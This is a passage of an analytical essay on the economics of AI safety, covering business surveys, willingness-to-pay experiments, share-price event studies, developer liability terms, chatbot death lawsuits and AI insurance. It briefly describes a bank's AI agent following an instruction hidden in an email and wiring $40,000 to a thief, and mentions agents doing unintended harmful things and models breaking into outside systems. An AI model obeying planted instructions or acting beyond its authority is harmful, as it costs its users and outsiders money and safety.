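This pattern arises because a buyer worried about a model usually has an easier remedy than leaving, such as a contract term, a time limit or a kill switch. Switching also helps only if the new supplier is safer, and in the summer of 2026 it was hard to tell which one would be. These episodes leave out potential customers who never approached a developer, such as a hospital that read about the July incidents and decided not to call.

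The developer's loss depends heavily on how the buyer responds. Suppose a bank pays $15 million a year. If it pauses for three months, the developer loses $3.75 million. If it halves its spending for good, the loss is worth $75 million today, at the 10% discount rate used earlier for the reputation model. If it leaves for good, the loss is $150 million. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a seller keeps its promises because cheated customers never return. A developer that expects customers to return in three months expects to lose only one-fortieth as much, so it has correspondingly less reason to be careful.

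## What surveys and experiments show about willingness to buy

Surveys can reach companies that quietly shelve AI projects, a decision that leaves no trace in court filings or developers' accounts. But surveys record stated preference, meaning what people say they want or would do. This often differs from observed preference, meaning what people do when they have to pay, which sales figures record. Most of the 2026 business surveys have a further weakness, because their sponsors sell remedies for the worries they asked about.

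### What the sponsors asked

Infobae's *El 49% de las grandes empresas españolas no ha frenado ningún proyecto* (2026) reports FTI Consulting's results, and Lagonsin's *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (2026) reports Riverbed's. IBM (2026) published its own results.

| Sponsor and what it sells | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| FTI Consulting: advice on communications, regulation and risk | 1,600 decision-makers in seven countries | 60% of large companies had slowed, paused or pulled back an AI deployment over reputational, regulatory or trust concerns |
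| IBM, with Oxford Economics: AI software and consulting | 1,667 chief AI officers and similar executives, April to June 2026 | 75% said that governance, risk or compliance delayed "AI-driven action" |
| Riverbed: software for monitoring networks and AI | 1,200 managers and technical staff in seven countries | 77% said their organisation hesitated to let AI make operational decisions without human approval |

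FTI's 60% is weaker evidence that perceived danger reduces developers' sales than it appears, because FTI asked about the previous twelve months and one slowed project was enough to count. If a company runs 18 AI projects and each has an independent 5% chance of such a delay during the year, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95^18, or 60%. The result is therefore compatible with 95% of projects going ahead on time. FTI also combined reputation, regulation and trust in a single question, so a bank waiting for a lawyer's opinion counts the same as one that had stopped trusting its supplier.

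Infobae also reports that 38% of companies had slowed nothing for these reasons, and that 22% put trust and control ahead of speed. Unreliable output was the most common worry in Spain, at 62%, five points above the average for all seven countries. Across all seven, 37% worried that competitors would deploy AI faster. Only about a quarter had tested a replacement for a critical supplier, so most would find it hard to switch if they lost trust in one.

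IBM's 75% figure measures reported delays, and an executive at a company that buys more AI every month could report a delay because a manager takes two days to approve an agent's recommendation. In the same survey, 71% thought their organisations risked falling behind competitors. British and Canadian respondents reported delays at similar rates, 77% and 73%, though there were only 100 and 67 of them, according to ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* and IBM.

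Riverbed's survey comes closest to showing distrust and spending rising together. Mousicos (2026), in *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less*, reports that hesitation rose by four points while 63% of respondents said they had increased spending on AI. That rise is barely larger than the 3.5 points or so by which two random samples of 1,200 can differ by chance, and survey panels are rarely truly random. Still, distrust is common. Lagonsin reports that 24% extensively trust AI's recommendations with limited human review, and 55% named security and compliance as a top challenge.

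Riverbed's marketing chief said in the same article that the company was "helping customers close these gaps". The numbers may still be accurate, but Riverbed had a commercial reason to ask about oversight and to publicise a shortage of it. The sponsors' interests also differ. KPMG, which advises companies on managing AI, found that 73% of leaders were confident they could manage AI's risks at scale, up from 57% one quarter earlier. As with Menlo's surveys of buyers' motives, answers that change so quickly are weak evidence.

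### Paused for safety or paused for cost

Companies also stop AI projects because the projects lose money. *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives* (2026) describes a study of corporate leaders in which half had scaled back or paused a rollout and 42% called the cost of running AI "largely invisible". According to IT-Online, Gartner surveyed 2,002 technology executives between May and July 2026 and put an AI project's chance of success at one in five.

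A manager whose chatbot was over budget and made the legal department nervous could truthfully give either reason for stopping it. If a consultancy asks only about trust, the manager will cite trust. That answer is also more flattering, since pausing out of caution makes a company look better run than misjudging its bills does. FTI's 60% and the study's 50% may therefore include some of the same projects.

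Worry about cost doesn't always reduce buying either. EY (2026) surveyed at least 500 senior American decision-makers. Of those whose companies paid for AI by usage, 98% said the cost had made them reconsider their approach. Yet 37% had considered expanding their rollout as a result, and only 15% had considered reducing it.

### What official surveys found

Statistical agencies, which have nothing to sell, ask firms that don't use AI why not. The U.S. Census Bureau added such questions to its regular business survey from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 117,000 responses, a response rate of around 10%, and estimates that 18% of American firms use AI.

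In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith looked at firms in the state with no plans to use AI in the next six months. About 63% said AI didn't apply to their work, 22% lacked knowledge of it, and 22% had concerns about privacy or security. Only 7% mentioned cost. Smith notes that the state's results are close to the national ones.

Many of those firms, such as roofing companies and hairdressers, were never likely to become large customers. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys a more relevant group, firms with at least ten employees that considered AI but still don't use it. Figures that the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry took from Eurostat's database show that 70% of them cited a lack of expertise in 2025, 54% cited unclear legal consequences and 53% cited data protection. The share citing data protection rose by about four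 points from 2024, while the share citing a lack of expertise barely changed.

Among German firms in the same position, only 12% of those with 250 or more employees said AI was not useful to them, compared with 23% of the smallest group, according to Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025). Ethical considerations, cited by 20% of the larger firms, were among the least chosen reasons and the only one on the German list that could cover harm to outsiders.

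*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of the British financial firms that responded were already using AI. Firms rated data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on its use. Among non-regulatory constraints, they ranked the safety, security and robustness of the models above a shortage of skills.

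| Official survey | Whom it asked | Top reason or constraint | Where risk ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census, North Carolina results in Smith | Firms with no plans to use AI | Not applicable, 63% | Joint second, 22% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Firms that considered AI but don't use it | Lack of expertise, 70% | Second and third, 54% and 53% |
| Destatis, 2024 | The same group in Germany, 250 or more employees | Lack of knowledge, 70% | Second and third, 58% and 57% |
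| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | Financial firms, most of them already using AI | Data protection, then model safety | First |

Risk matters more to firms that are closer to buying and more closely supervised, as the commercial argument for safety predicts. The share of firms that appear worried depends on which firms are counted. Euronews (2026) reports that 7.95% of all European businesses cite data protection as a concern, while Eurostat reports 53% of those that had considered AI but not used it. These are much the same finding, because only about one firm in seven was in the second group.

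These survey results do not show that worried industries buy less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 50% to 60% of very large American firms in finance, information and professional services use AI, far above the national average. Banks have more desk work that AI can do than builders or shopkeepers do, and this may outweigh their greater caution. The agencies also asked about AI in general, not about particular developers. A firm worried about data protection may distrust every developer equally, in which case no developer gains by being more trustworthy.

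### How caution and spending can rise together

Suppose a bank expects an AI agent to save it $10 million a year and make mistakes that cost it $4 million. A better model then arrives that can do more of the work, so the expected savings rise to $18 million, but it also has access to more systems, so the expected cost of mistakes rises to $7 million. The bank has good reason to be more worried, but its expected net gain has risen from $6 million to $11 million. It will therefore report greater concern in a survey and also buy more.

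Part of the extra spending may pay for caution. A bank that distrusts an agent can have a second model check the first one's answers, and the developer may earn money from both. Companies also have no agent incidents to worry about until they start using agents. The 2,000 technology executives in an earlier survey by IBM (2026) reported an average of 54 cases in one year of an agent doing something unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. Of those executives, 59% named security and compliance as top barriers to using more agents. They also expected AI to grow from just under 15% of their technology budgets in 2025 to nearly 25% by 2027.

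Riverbed's respondents were hesitant to let AI act alone, which is different from being hesitant to buy it. Pogorelec's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 90% wanted to move towards autonomous operations within two years, and that most of them meant AI that proposes actions and people who approve them. IBM's November survey suggests that control over AI may increase its use. Executives with the best results were nearly four times as likely as the rest to say they could quickly pause or redirect an AI system, and 96% of them let AI output trigger actions automatically, against 40% of the others. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) notes that IBM found associations but did not establish that the practices caused the results.

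Companies have recently predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. A paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compares firms' plans with what they did six months later. In late 2023 firms greatly overestimated how fast AI use would grow, but by the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and a little over 21% later reported doing so, according to TechInformed. So statements about plans deserve more trust than statements about feelings. The 2026 surveys mostly measure feelings, and contain hardly any evidence of what a buyer would pay for a safer model.

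### Putting a price on safety

Experimenters can better estimate what people would pay by having them choose between products. In a discrete-choice experiment, also called choice-based conjoint analysis, each participant picks one of several versions of a product that differ in price and a few features. From many such choices, a statistical model can estimate how much each feature adds to the product's appeal and how much each extra dollar takes away. Dividing the first by the second gives willingness to pay for that feature.

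In *The Value of Online Privacy* (2013), the economists Scott Savage and Donald Waldman had American consumers choose among smartphone apps that differed in price, in whether they carried advertising, and in which personal information they collected. The average consumer would make a one-time payment of $1.19 per app to hide their location, $2.28 to hide their browsing history and $4.05 to hide their contacts.

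With invented coefficients that reproduce the last figure, the arithmetic goes like this. Hiding contacts adds 1.62 to an app's appeal and each dollar of price subtracts 0.40, so willingness to pay is 1.62 ÷ 0.40 = $4.05. If two apps are otherwise identical and the private one costs $2 more, its advantage is 1.62 − 0.80 = 0.82. The model then predicts that the share of people choosing it will be

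1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.82) = 69%.

At a price difference of $4.05 the advantage is zero and the two apps split the market equally.

People in these experiments usually make hypothetical payments. Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared hypothetical and real payments across 28 studies in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, and found that the typical hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, though the gap was much wider in some studies.

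People still pay something for privacy when they spend real money. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2011), participants bought goods online, and some saw a rating of each shop's privacy practices next to the search results. Those participants paid about 60 cents more on a $15 purchase to buy from a shop that protected their data. The premium is small, at 4%. It appeared only when the rating was easy to see, which fits the argument that buyers reward safety they can recognise.

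Buyers may be less careful with other people's safety than with their own. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker offered MIT students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students much more willing to hand over genuine addresses, even students who said they cared about privacy. In Savage and Waldman's study, consumers valued their contact lists more than anything else they could hide. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, and only the pizza study involved a real temptation. But giving away a friend's address is closer to harming outsiders than most things experimenters measure.

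Tests of safety labels on AI have so far measured trust rather than willingness to pay. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed and surveyed people who were not buying for a company. Among the 302 survey respondents, a label showing an independent audit increased both trust in an AI system and willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could settle worries about data more easily than worries about how well the model worked.

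An experiment for banks could use the same method. Managers who buy software would choose between AI models that differ in price, accuracy, how long the developer keeps their data, and how often planted instructions fool the model. The most important feature would be an auditor's finding on whether the model helps strangers attack hospitals. If managers paid for protections for their own bank but nothing for a good audit finding, the critics who say that buyers ignore harm to outsiders would be right. If they paid for both, the founders of Anthropic would have much better evidence than they do now that buyers will pay for safety. The managers would need to know the other features precisely, or they might treat the audit as a hint about how the model would behave inside the bank.

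### What share prices record

Investors also react to incidents, and they do so with real money. An event study measures how far a company's share price moved on the day of some news beyond what the rest of the market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

In February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which its chatbot, Bard, made a factual error about a space telescope. On 8 February, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 7.7%, cutting its market value by roughly $100 billion, while the S&P 500 index fell by about 1.1%. The abnormal return is the share's return minus (α + β × the market's return), where α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it follows the market. With α at 0 and β at 1, the abnormal return is −7.7% − (−1.1%) = −6.6%.

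Google's share price fell after its chatbot made a mistake, probably because the mistake added to investors' fear that Google was falling behind. Microsoft had presented a rival search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, the day before. An event study can measure the size of a market reaction much better than the reason for it, and a single event is poor evidence because other news always arrives at the same time.

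Economists have studied many more data breaches. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a smaller loss of about 0.6% on the day of the news, which faded afterwards. For a company worth $50 billion, those losses would be about $1 billion and $300 million. Either sum would pay for a lot of security work, but the losses reflect expected lawsuits and fines as well as lost customers. A breach also harms the buyers themselves, whose records leak, so these studies are weak evidence of how investors would treat a developer whose model had hurt strangers.

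Cavusoglu and colleagues also found that companies selling security products gained about 1.4% when another company was breached. AI incidents could have a similar effect, with worried banks spending less on agents and some of that money going to firms like Riverbed.

The most important developers are hard to study through share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when their models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. Google is publicly traded, but AI sales to businesses are a small part of its value. If those sales made up 5% of its value and an incident permanently destroyed a tenth of them, the shares should fall by 0.5%. They often move more than that on a day without news.

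### Fear of one supplier or fear of AI

With all these methods, it is hard to tell whether a nervous buyer blames one developer or the whole technology. This matters to the commercial argument because a careful developer gains from a rival's accident only if customers see a difference between the two.

An experimenter could separate the two by asking managers to divide an imaginary budget of $10 million among developer A, developer B and software that uses no AI. Some managers, chosen at random so that the two groups were otherwise alike, would first read about an accident at developer A. These invented results show the two extremes.

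| What managers read, and how they react | Developer A | Developer B | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Accident at A, and they fear A | $2 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Accident at A, and they fear AI in general | $3 million | $3 million | $4 million |

Developer A loses money either way, so only developer B's sales can show whether buyers reward B for having avoided the accident, as in the second row, or punish it for an accident it didn't cause, as in the third. After the July incidents, banks put time limits on every developer's agents, which looks more like the third row. The experimenter could then vary the accident, so that some managers read about leaked client files and others about an attack on a hospital they had never dealt with.

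Payment records would allow a similar test with real money. Suppose that in the three months after an event that makes Anthropic look risky, spending on Anthropic grows by 20% among banks and 50% among software companies, while spending on OpenAI grows by 35% among banks and 45% among software companies. Banks lag software companies by 30 points for Anthropic and by 10 points for OpenAI. The 20-point difference is an estimate of how much the event hurt Anthropic among banks in particular. It removes the effects of anything that slowed all AI buying by banks, and of anything that made Claude more or less attractive to everyone.

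The Pentagon's label on Anthropic would suit this test fairly well because it named only one developer, though banks with military customers would need to be counted separately. The July incidents are a poor fit because both developers disclosed one. Ramp's payment records include too few banks. Amazon and Google bill both banks and software companies for several developers' models, so they could probably make the comparison already. But they own stakes in Anthropic, which gives them little reason to publish an unfavorable result.

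## Who pays when AI does harm: contracts, lawsuits and insurance

A share price reflects only what investors expect an accident to cost. The loss may fall on the victim, the company that used the AI, its software supplier, an insurer or the developer, depending on the law and on the contracts between them.

Suppose a thief hides an instruction in an email, and a bank's AI agent follows it and sends him $40,000 from a customer's account. When the customer complains, the bank will usually have to refund the money. The bank then asks the software company that sold it the agent to cover the loss, and the software company asks the developer whose model the agent runs on. The developer may pay nothing, even if the customer recovers the full amount.

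### What developers promise to pay

Business customers of Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which include a valuable indemnity (a promise to pay legal claims against the customer). If someone sues a customer, alleging that Claude's training data or answers violated the plaintiff's intellectual property, Anthropic defends the case and pays the judgment, with no upper limit. OpenAI makes a similar promise. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes copyright protection as standard for certain customers.

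The promise has exceptions. Anthropic won't pay if the claim arises from material the customer supplied or from changes the customer made to an answer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses the protection if it switched off a relevant filter or ignored a citation.

Neither company's published terms include an indemnity for a wrong answer, a leaked file or an unauthorised payment. A customer who suffers one of these has to claim damages. Anthropic's terms generally rule out compensation for indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost business, and they cap compensation for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

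If a bank pays an AI developer $10 million a year and an accident costs the bank $500 million, the developer owes at most $10 million, or 2% of the loss. If the whole loss came from customers leaving, the developer would owe nothing. Even the $10 million isn't guaranteed. Anthropic supplies its answers "as is" and customers agree to check them before relying on them, so the bank would have to show that Anthropic had broken some other duty.

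A cap on liability greatly reduces the developer's reason to prevent an accident. Suppose an accident would cause $500 million in losses at a bank, and the contract caps the developer's liability at $10 million. A safeguard that costs the developer $1 million a year would lower the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. This would reduce the expected loss to the bank and the developer together by 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a year. The developer would need more than ten customers like this one before the reduction in its liability exceeded the cost of the safeguard.

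Because the cap depends on fees, it also doesn't reflect how much harm a failure could do. A hospital that spends $50,000 a year on a model that helps sort urgent cases could claim at most $50,000, while a software company that spends $50 million a year on a coding model could claim up to $50 million for a less serious failure.

OpenAI's May 2025 terms had the same 12-month cap but lifted it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's standard terms make no such exception, but for American customers they are governed by California law, which doesn't let a company limit its liability for deliberately injuring someone. If OpenAI breached its security commitments, a customer could also claim indirect losses, but the cap would still apply unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent.

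OpenAI also makes customers responsible in the areas regulated buyers care about most. Under its November 2026 terms, customers are responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including payments. Its services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", and its financial products are for information only. A hospital or bank can still use them, but will struggle to argue that OpenAI promised they were fit for the job.

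A company that builds an application on OpenAI's model has to cover claims against OpenAI that arise from that application. The software company that sold the bank its agent could therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal bill as well as its own. Anthropic asks its customers to cover less, mainly claims over what they put into Claude and over forbidden uses.

Anthropic also accepts no liability when the law requires it to suspend a service, so customers on its standard terms could not claim compensation when the government's order took two models offline in June 2026.

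Large banks negotiate their own contracts, which are rarely public. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, but these may be no more than the copyright promise in its standard terms. Outsiders cannot tell whether the biggest regulated buyers have also won uncapped indemnities for wrong answers or runaway agents, which would be strong evidence for the commercial argument.

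### Copyright claims reached the developer

Contracts limit what customers can recover, but they don't normally bind people who never agreed to them. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, limit its liability "to you or any third party" to a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone harmed by the model who wasn't a customer could reasonably argue that they never agreed to that limit. They would still have to show which model was involved and that it caused their injury, which is why the successful claims so far have come from people who could easily trace the harm.

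Authors had a particularly strong position against Anthropic because the pirated books were on its computers. American copyright law also lets authors claim damages without proving that they lost sales, from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. With about 500,000 books at issue, the possible damages ran from $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

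A court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that Anthropic paid $300 million during 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. Music publishers, Canadian authors and news publishers have brought similar claims, which Anthropic disputes.

The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but the company had already made a more important change. According to the judge's ruling in June 2025, Anthropic had become wary of pirated books for legal reasons, and in February 2024 it hired a former Google book-scanning executive to obtain books in other ways. It then bought and scanned printed copies in bulk. The authors didn't sue until August 2024, so the lawsuit can't have caused the change, but the fear of one probably did. Liability should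 work this way, with a company changing its conduct because it expects to pay. In this case it worked for a harm with a fixed price, obvious victims and good evidence, and it didn't change how Claude behaves.

### Suits over users' deaths

Families have also sued developers over the deaths of relatives who used chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented or famous characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had used the app and died by suicide. She alleged that it failed to alert a parent or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, some over deaths.

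Both companies changed their products soon after the first suits.

| When | Pressure on the company | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | In the same week, a pop-up directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide hotline |
| December 2024 | Families in Texas sue Character.AI | Days later, the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Parental controls arrive in ChatGPT about a month later |
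| September and October 2025 | A federal inquiry and a new California law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chats for under-18s |

The timing makes it likely that the lawsuits affected when these changes came. It is weaker evidence that the changes wouldn't have happened without the lawsuits, since a safety feature takes more than a day to design and both firms were probably already working on some of them. Character.AI's strictest measure came a year after Garcia sued and about two weeks after California's governor signed the law. The lawsuits may have contributed to the law too, as the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) credits them with prompting California politicians to act.

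The prospect of damages, along with bad publicity and new laws, was enough to make Character.AI change its product before it had paid any damages to these families. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent* reports that the company and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle five cases, but the agreements were neither final nor paid when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

The lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and that it blamed the cost of computing power and AI staff as well as legal expenses. Investigations by American states and several governments added to the pressure. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed "potential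 litigation related liabilities" alongside its high costs.

The bankruptcy may also leave little for victims. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology, and in early December Character.AI announced that a bid of just over $32 million had won its platform at auction, subject to the court's approval. The families now have to wait with the company's other creditors. They may do better against Google, which is a defendant in the same cases and can afford to pay.

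In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' claim, OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use. It argued that Adam had broken rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm or without a parent's consent, and it cited the clause under which users accept the service at their own risk. If courts accept such arguments, consumer terms could protect developers much as business terms do.

A lawsuit filed in December 2025 comes closer to a case of harm to outsiders. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Adams had no agreement with OpenAI about her son's use of ChatGPT. But her family could find the conversations and identify the model, which victims of a cyberattack usually can't do.

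### Product liability in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make some of these claims easier. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by that date. Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

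The directive counts software as a product, which had long been disputed, and this includes AI that runs in the cloud. The company that trained a model can be liable as the maker of a component if another company builds the model into a defective product. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely. These rules help victims, who usually know less than the developer about how the product works. A company also can't use a contract to avoid this liability, so a $100 cap would not limit a European claim for an injury.

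The directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. A bank that loses $500 million gets nothing under it, and neither does a law firm with a ruined brief or a customer who loses only money. They have to rely on contracts or on other national laws.

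Whether the directive covers a criminal's use of a model is less clear. Courts judge defects partly by how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a court might decide that a model that readily helps with cyberattacks is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. It might equally decide that the attack was the criminal's doing. A developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This defence could be strong for a new kind of AI failure.

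The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over careless conduct involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

In the United States, injured people mostly depend on state law, which judges apply to AI case by case. In May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. The ruling was preliminary and bound no other court, but later plaintiffs can cite it. The 1996 law that shields websites from claims over what their users post fits chatbots badly, since the company's own model writes the answers.

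Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself in California courts by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The state's companion chatbot law lets injured users claim at least $1,000 for each violation. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would treat AI systems as products nationwide.

When a business has lost only money, American courts generally limit it to claims under its contract. A bank usually can't avoid the liability cap in its contract by suing for negligence, and Anthropic's terms expressly apply the cap to negligence and product liability claims. In both the US and Europe, product liability law makes developers pay mainly for injuries to people, and banks mostly bear the losses that make them cautious.

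### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

A company that bears a loss may have insurance. Most businesses buy general liability cover, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Older policies rarely mention AI, so they may cover an accident that involves it. But by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in such policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't have to put a filed exclusion in every policy, and the rollout so far has been limited.

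An insurance policy that excludes claims "for" an AI error excludes less than one that excludes claims "arising out of" AI-generated output. The broader wording might apply to a factory accident because a chatbot had drafted the safety notice.

Specialist policies are appearing to fill the gaps. The German insurer Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. But some policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, so a bank may not be covered if its supplier replaces the model. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could describe any large language model. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this with the early years of cyber insurance. Insurers at first covered hacking unintentionally under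 ordinary policies, then excluded it, and a separate market eventually developed.

A buyer without insurance might use less AI or demand a safer model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, shows how strong this effect can be with the example of Iranian oil. Tankers that lost their insurance couldn't unload the oil, so their owners stopped carrying it. The comparison is imperfect because ports can turn away an uninsured tanker, whereas a law firm can keep using a chatbot after its insurer excludes AI. AI adoption has kept rising while insurers have been filing exclusions.

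Developers have trouble buying enough insurance. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, saying the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for model providers. He thinks insurers couldn't afford a mistake by one provider that caused losses at many customers at once. Insurance normally works because few policyholders have accidents in the same year. If 1,000 companies each have a separate 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, an insurer expects to pay about $100 million and can plan for it. If all 1,000 depend on one model with a 1% chance of failing, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

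Anthropic similarly warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also expected that people might sue it over what its models did. It added that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient," according to a summary quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

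Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic expects a disaster. The warnings about insurance are still credible, because Aon's broker agrees with them and Anthropic has already had a large uninsured loss. Sellers reports that its insurance didn't fully pay for the copyright settlement.

### When insurers make a company more careful

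Many people hope that insurers will make AI safer, as they have done with buildings, where a fire insurer may insist on sprinklers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when that is realistic. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company didn't fund the research.

An insurer can reduce harm by charging risky clients more, inspecting them, refusing to cover them unless they meet certain standards, or funding safety research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for an accident. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout cites insurers that failed to reduce harm because they underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

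He expects insurers to add least for product accidents and small risks, which customers and courts already give companies reasons to avoid, and most for catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers. The market gives a company little reason to be careful about those catastrophes, and the company may be judgment-proof, meaning it doesn't own enough to pay what a court could award.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which is worth $10 billion, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that halves this chance saves the developer only $5 million a year in expected losses. If the law required the developer to carry $50 billion of insurance against catastrophes, a premium that just covered the expected payout would be $50 million a year, and the precaution would cut it to $25 million. Together with the $5 million in expected losses, the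 precaution would then save the developer $30 million a year, six times as much as without insurance.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise it charges $50 million either way, and the developer again has only its own $5 million incentive to take it. A judgment-proof company also won't buy such a policy voluntarily, because it would be spending its own money to compensate strangers for losses it could never have paid.

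Too much insurance can remove a developer's financial reason to prevent smaller accidents. A developer with a 1 in 500 yearly chance of causing $5 billion of damage would expect to lose $10 million a year without insurance, which gives it a strong financial reason to prevent the accident. It would lose that reason if an insurer covered the full loss and couldn't check its conduct.

Trout therefore rejects a requirement to insure against everything and proposes one limited to catastrophes that ordinary policies leave out. One specialised insurer would cover the few major developers. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so that each developer would have a financial interest in the others' safety. He would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the risk stays with that company.

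American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Each reactor operator buys private insurance and must also contribute to a common fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers. But nuclear insurers have decades of records on a fixed number of known sites, while an insurer of AI developers would have to price a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet, on models that change every few months. Trout thinks the arrangement won't form unless lawmakers require it. Until they do, insurance mostly spreads the cost of ordinary failures among buyers.

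### Which harms liability makes expensive

The amount a developer can expect to pay depends more on the kind of victim than on how bad the harm is.

| Harm | Who can claim | What limits the developer's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books and songs | Rights holders | Not much, since the law fixes damages for each work |
| A user's death or injury | The user or the family | Proof that the chatbot caused it, and the developer's ability to pay |
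| A bank's or law firm's losses | The customer, under its contract | Usually a year's fees |
| A stranger's cyberattack using the model | The hospital or its patients | Identifying the model, and the criminal's own responsibility |
| A disaster that costs more than the developer owns | Everyone harmed | The developer's assets |

Of these harms, only copyright infringement has clearly cost a developer a large sum in liability. Lawsuits over deaths have contributed to product changes, along with other pressures. Liability gives regulated buyers little leverage beyond the threat of taking their business elsewhere. Permanently losing a customer who pays $8,000 a month may cost the developer far more than the $96,000 liability cap.

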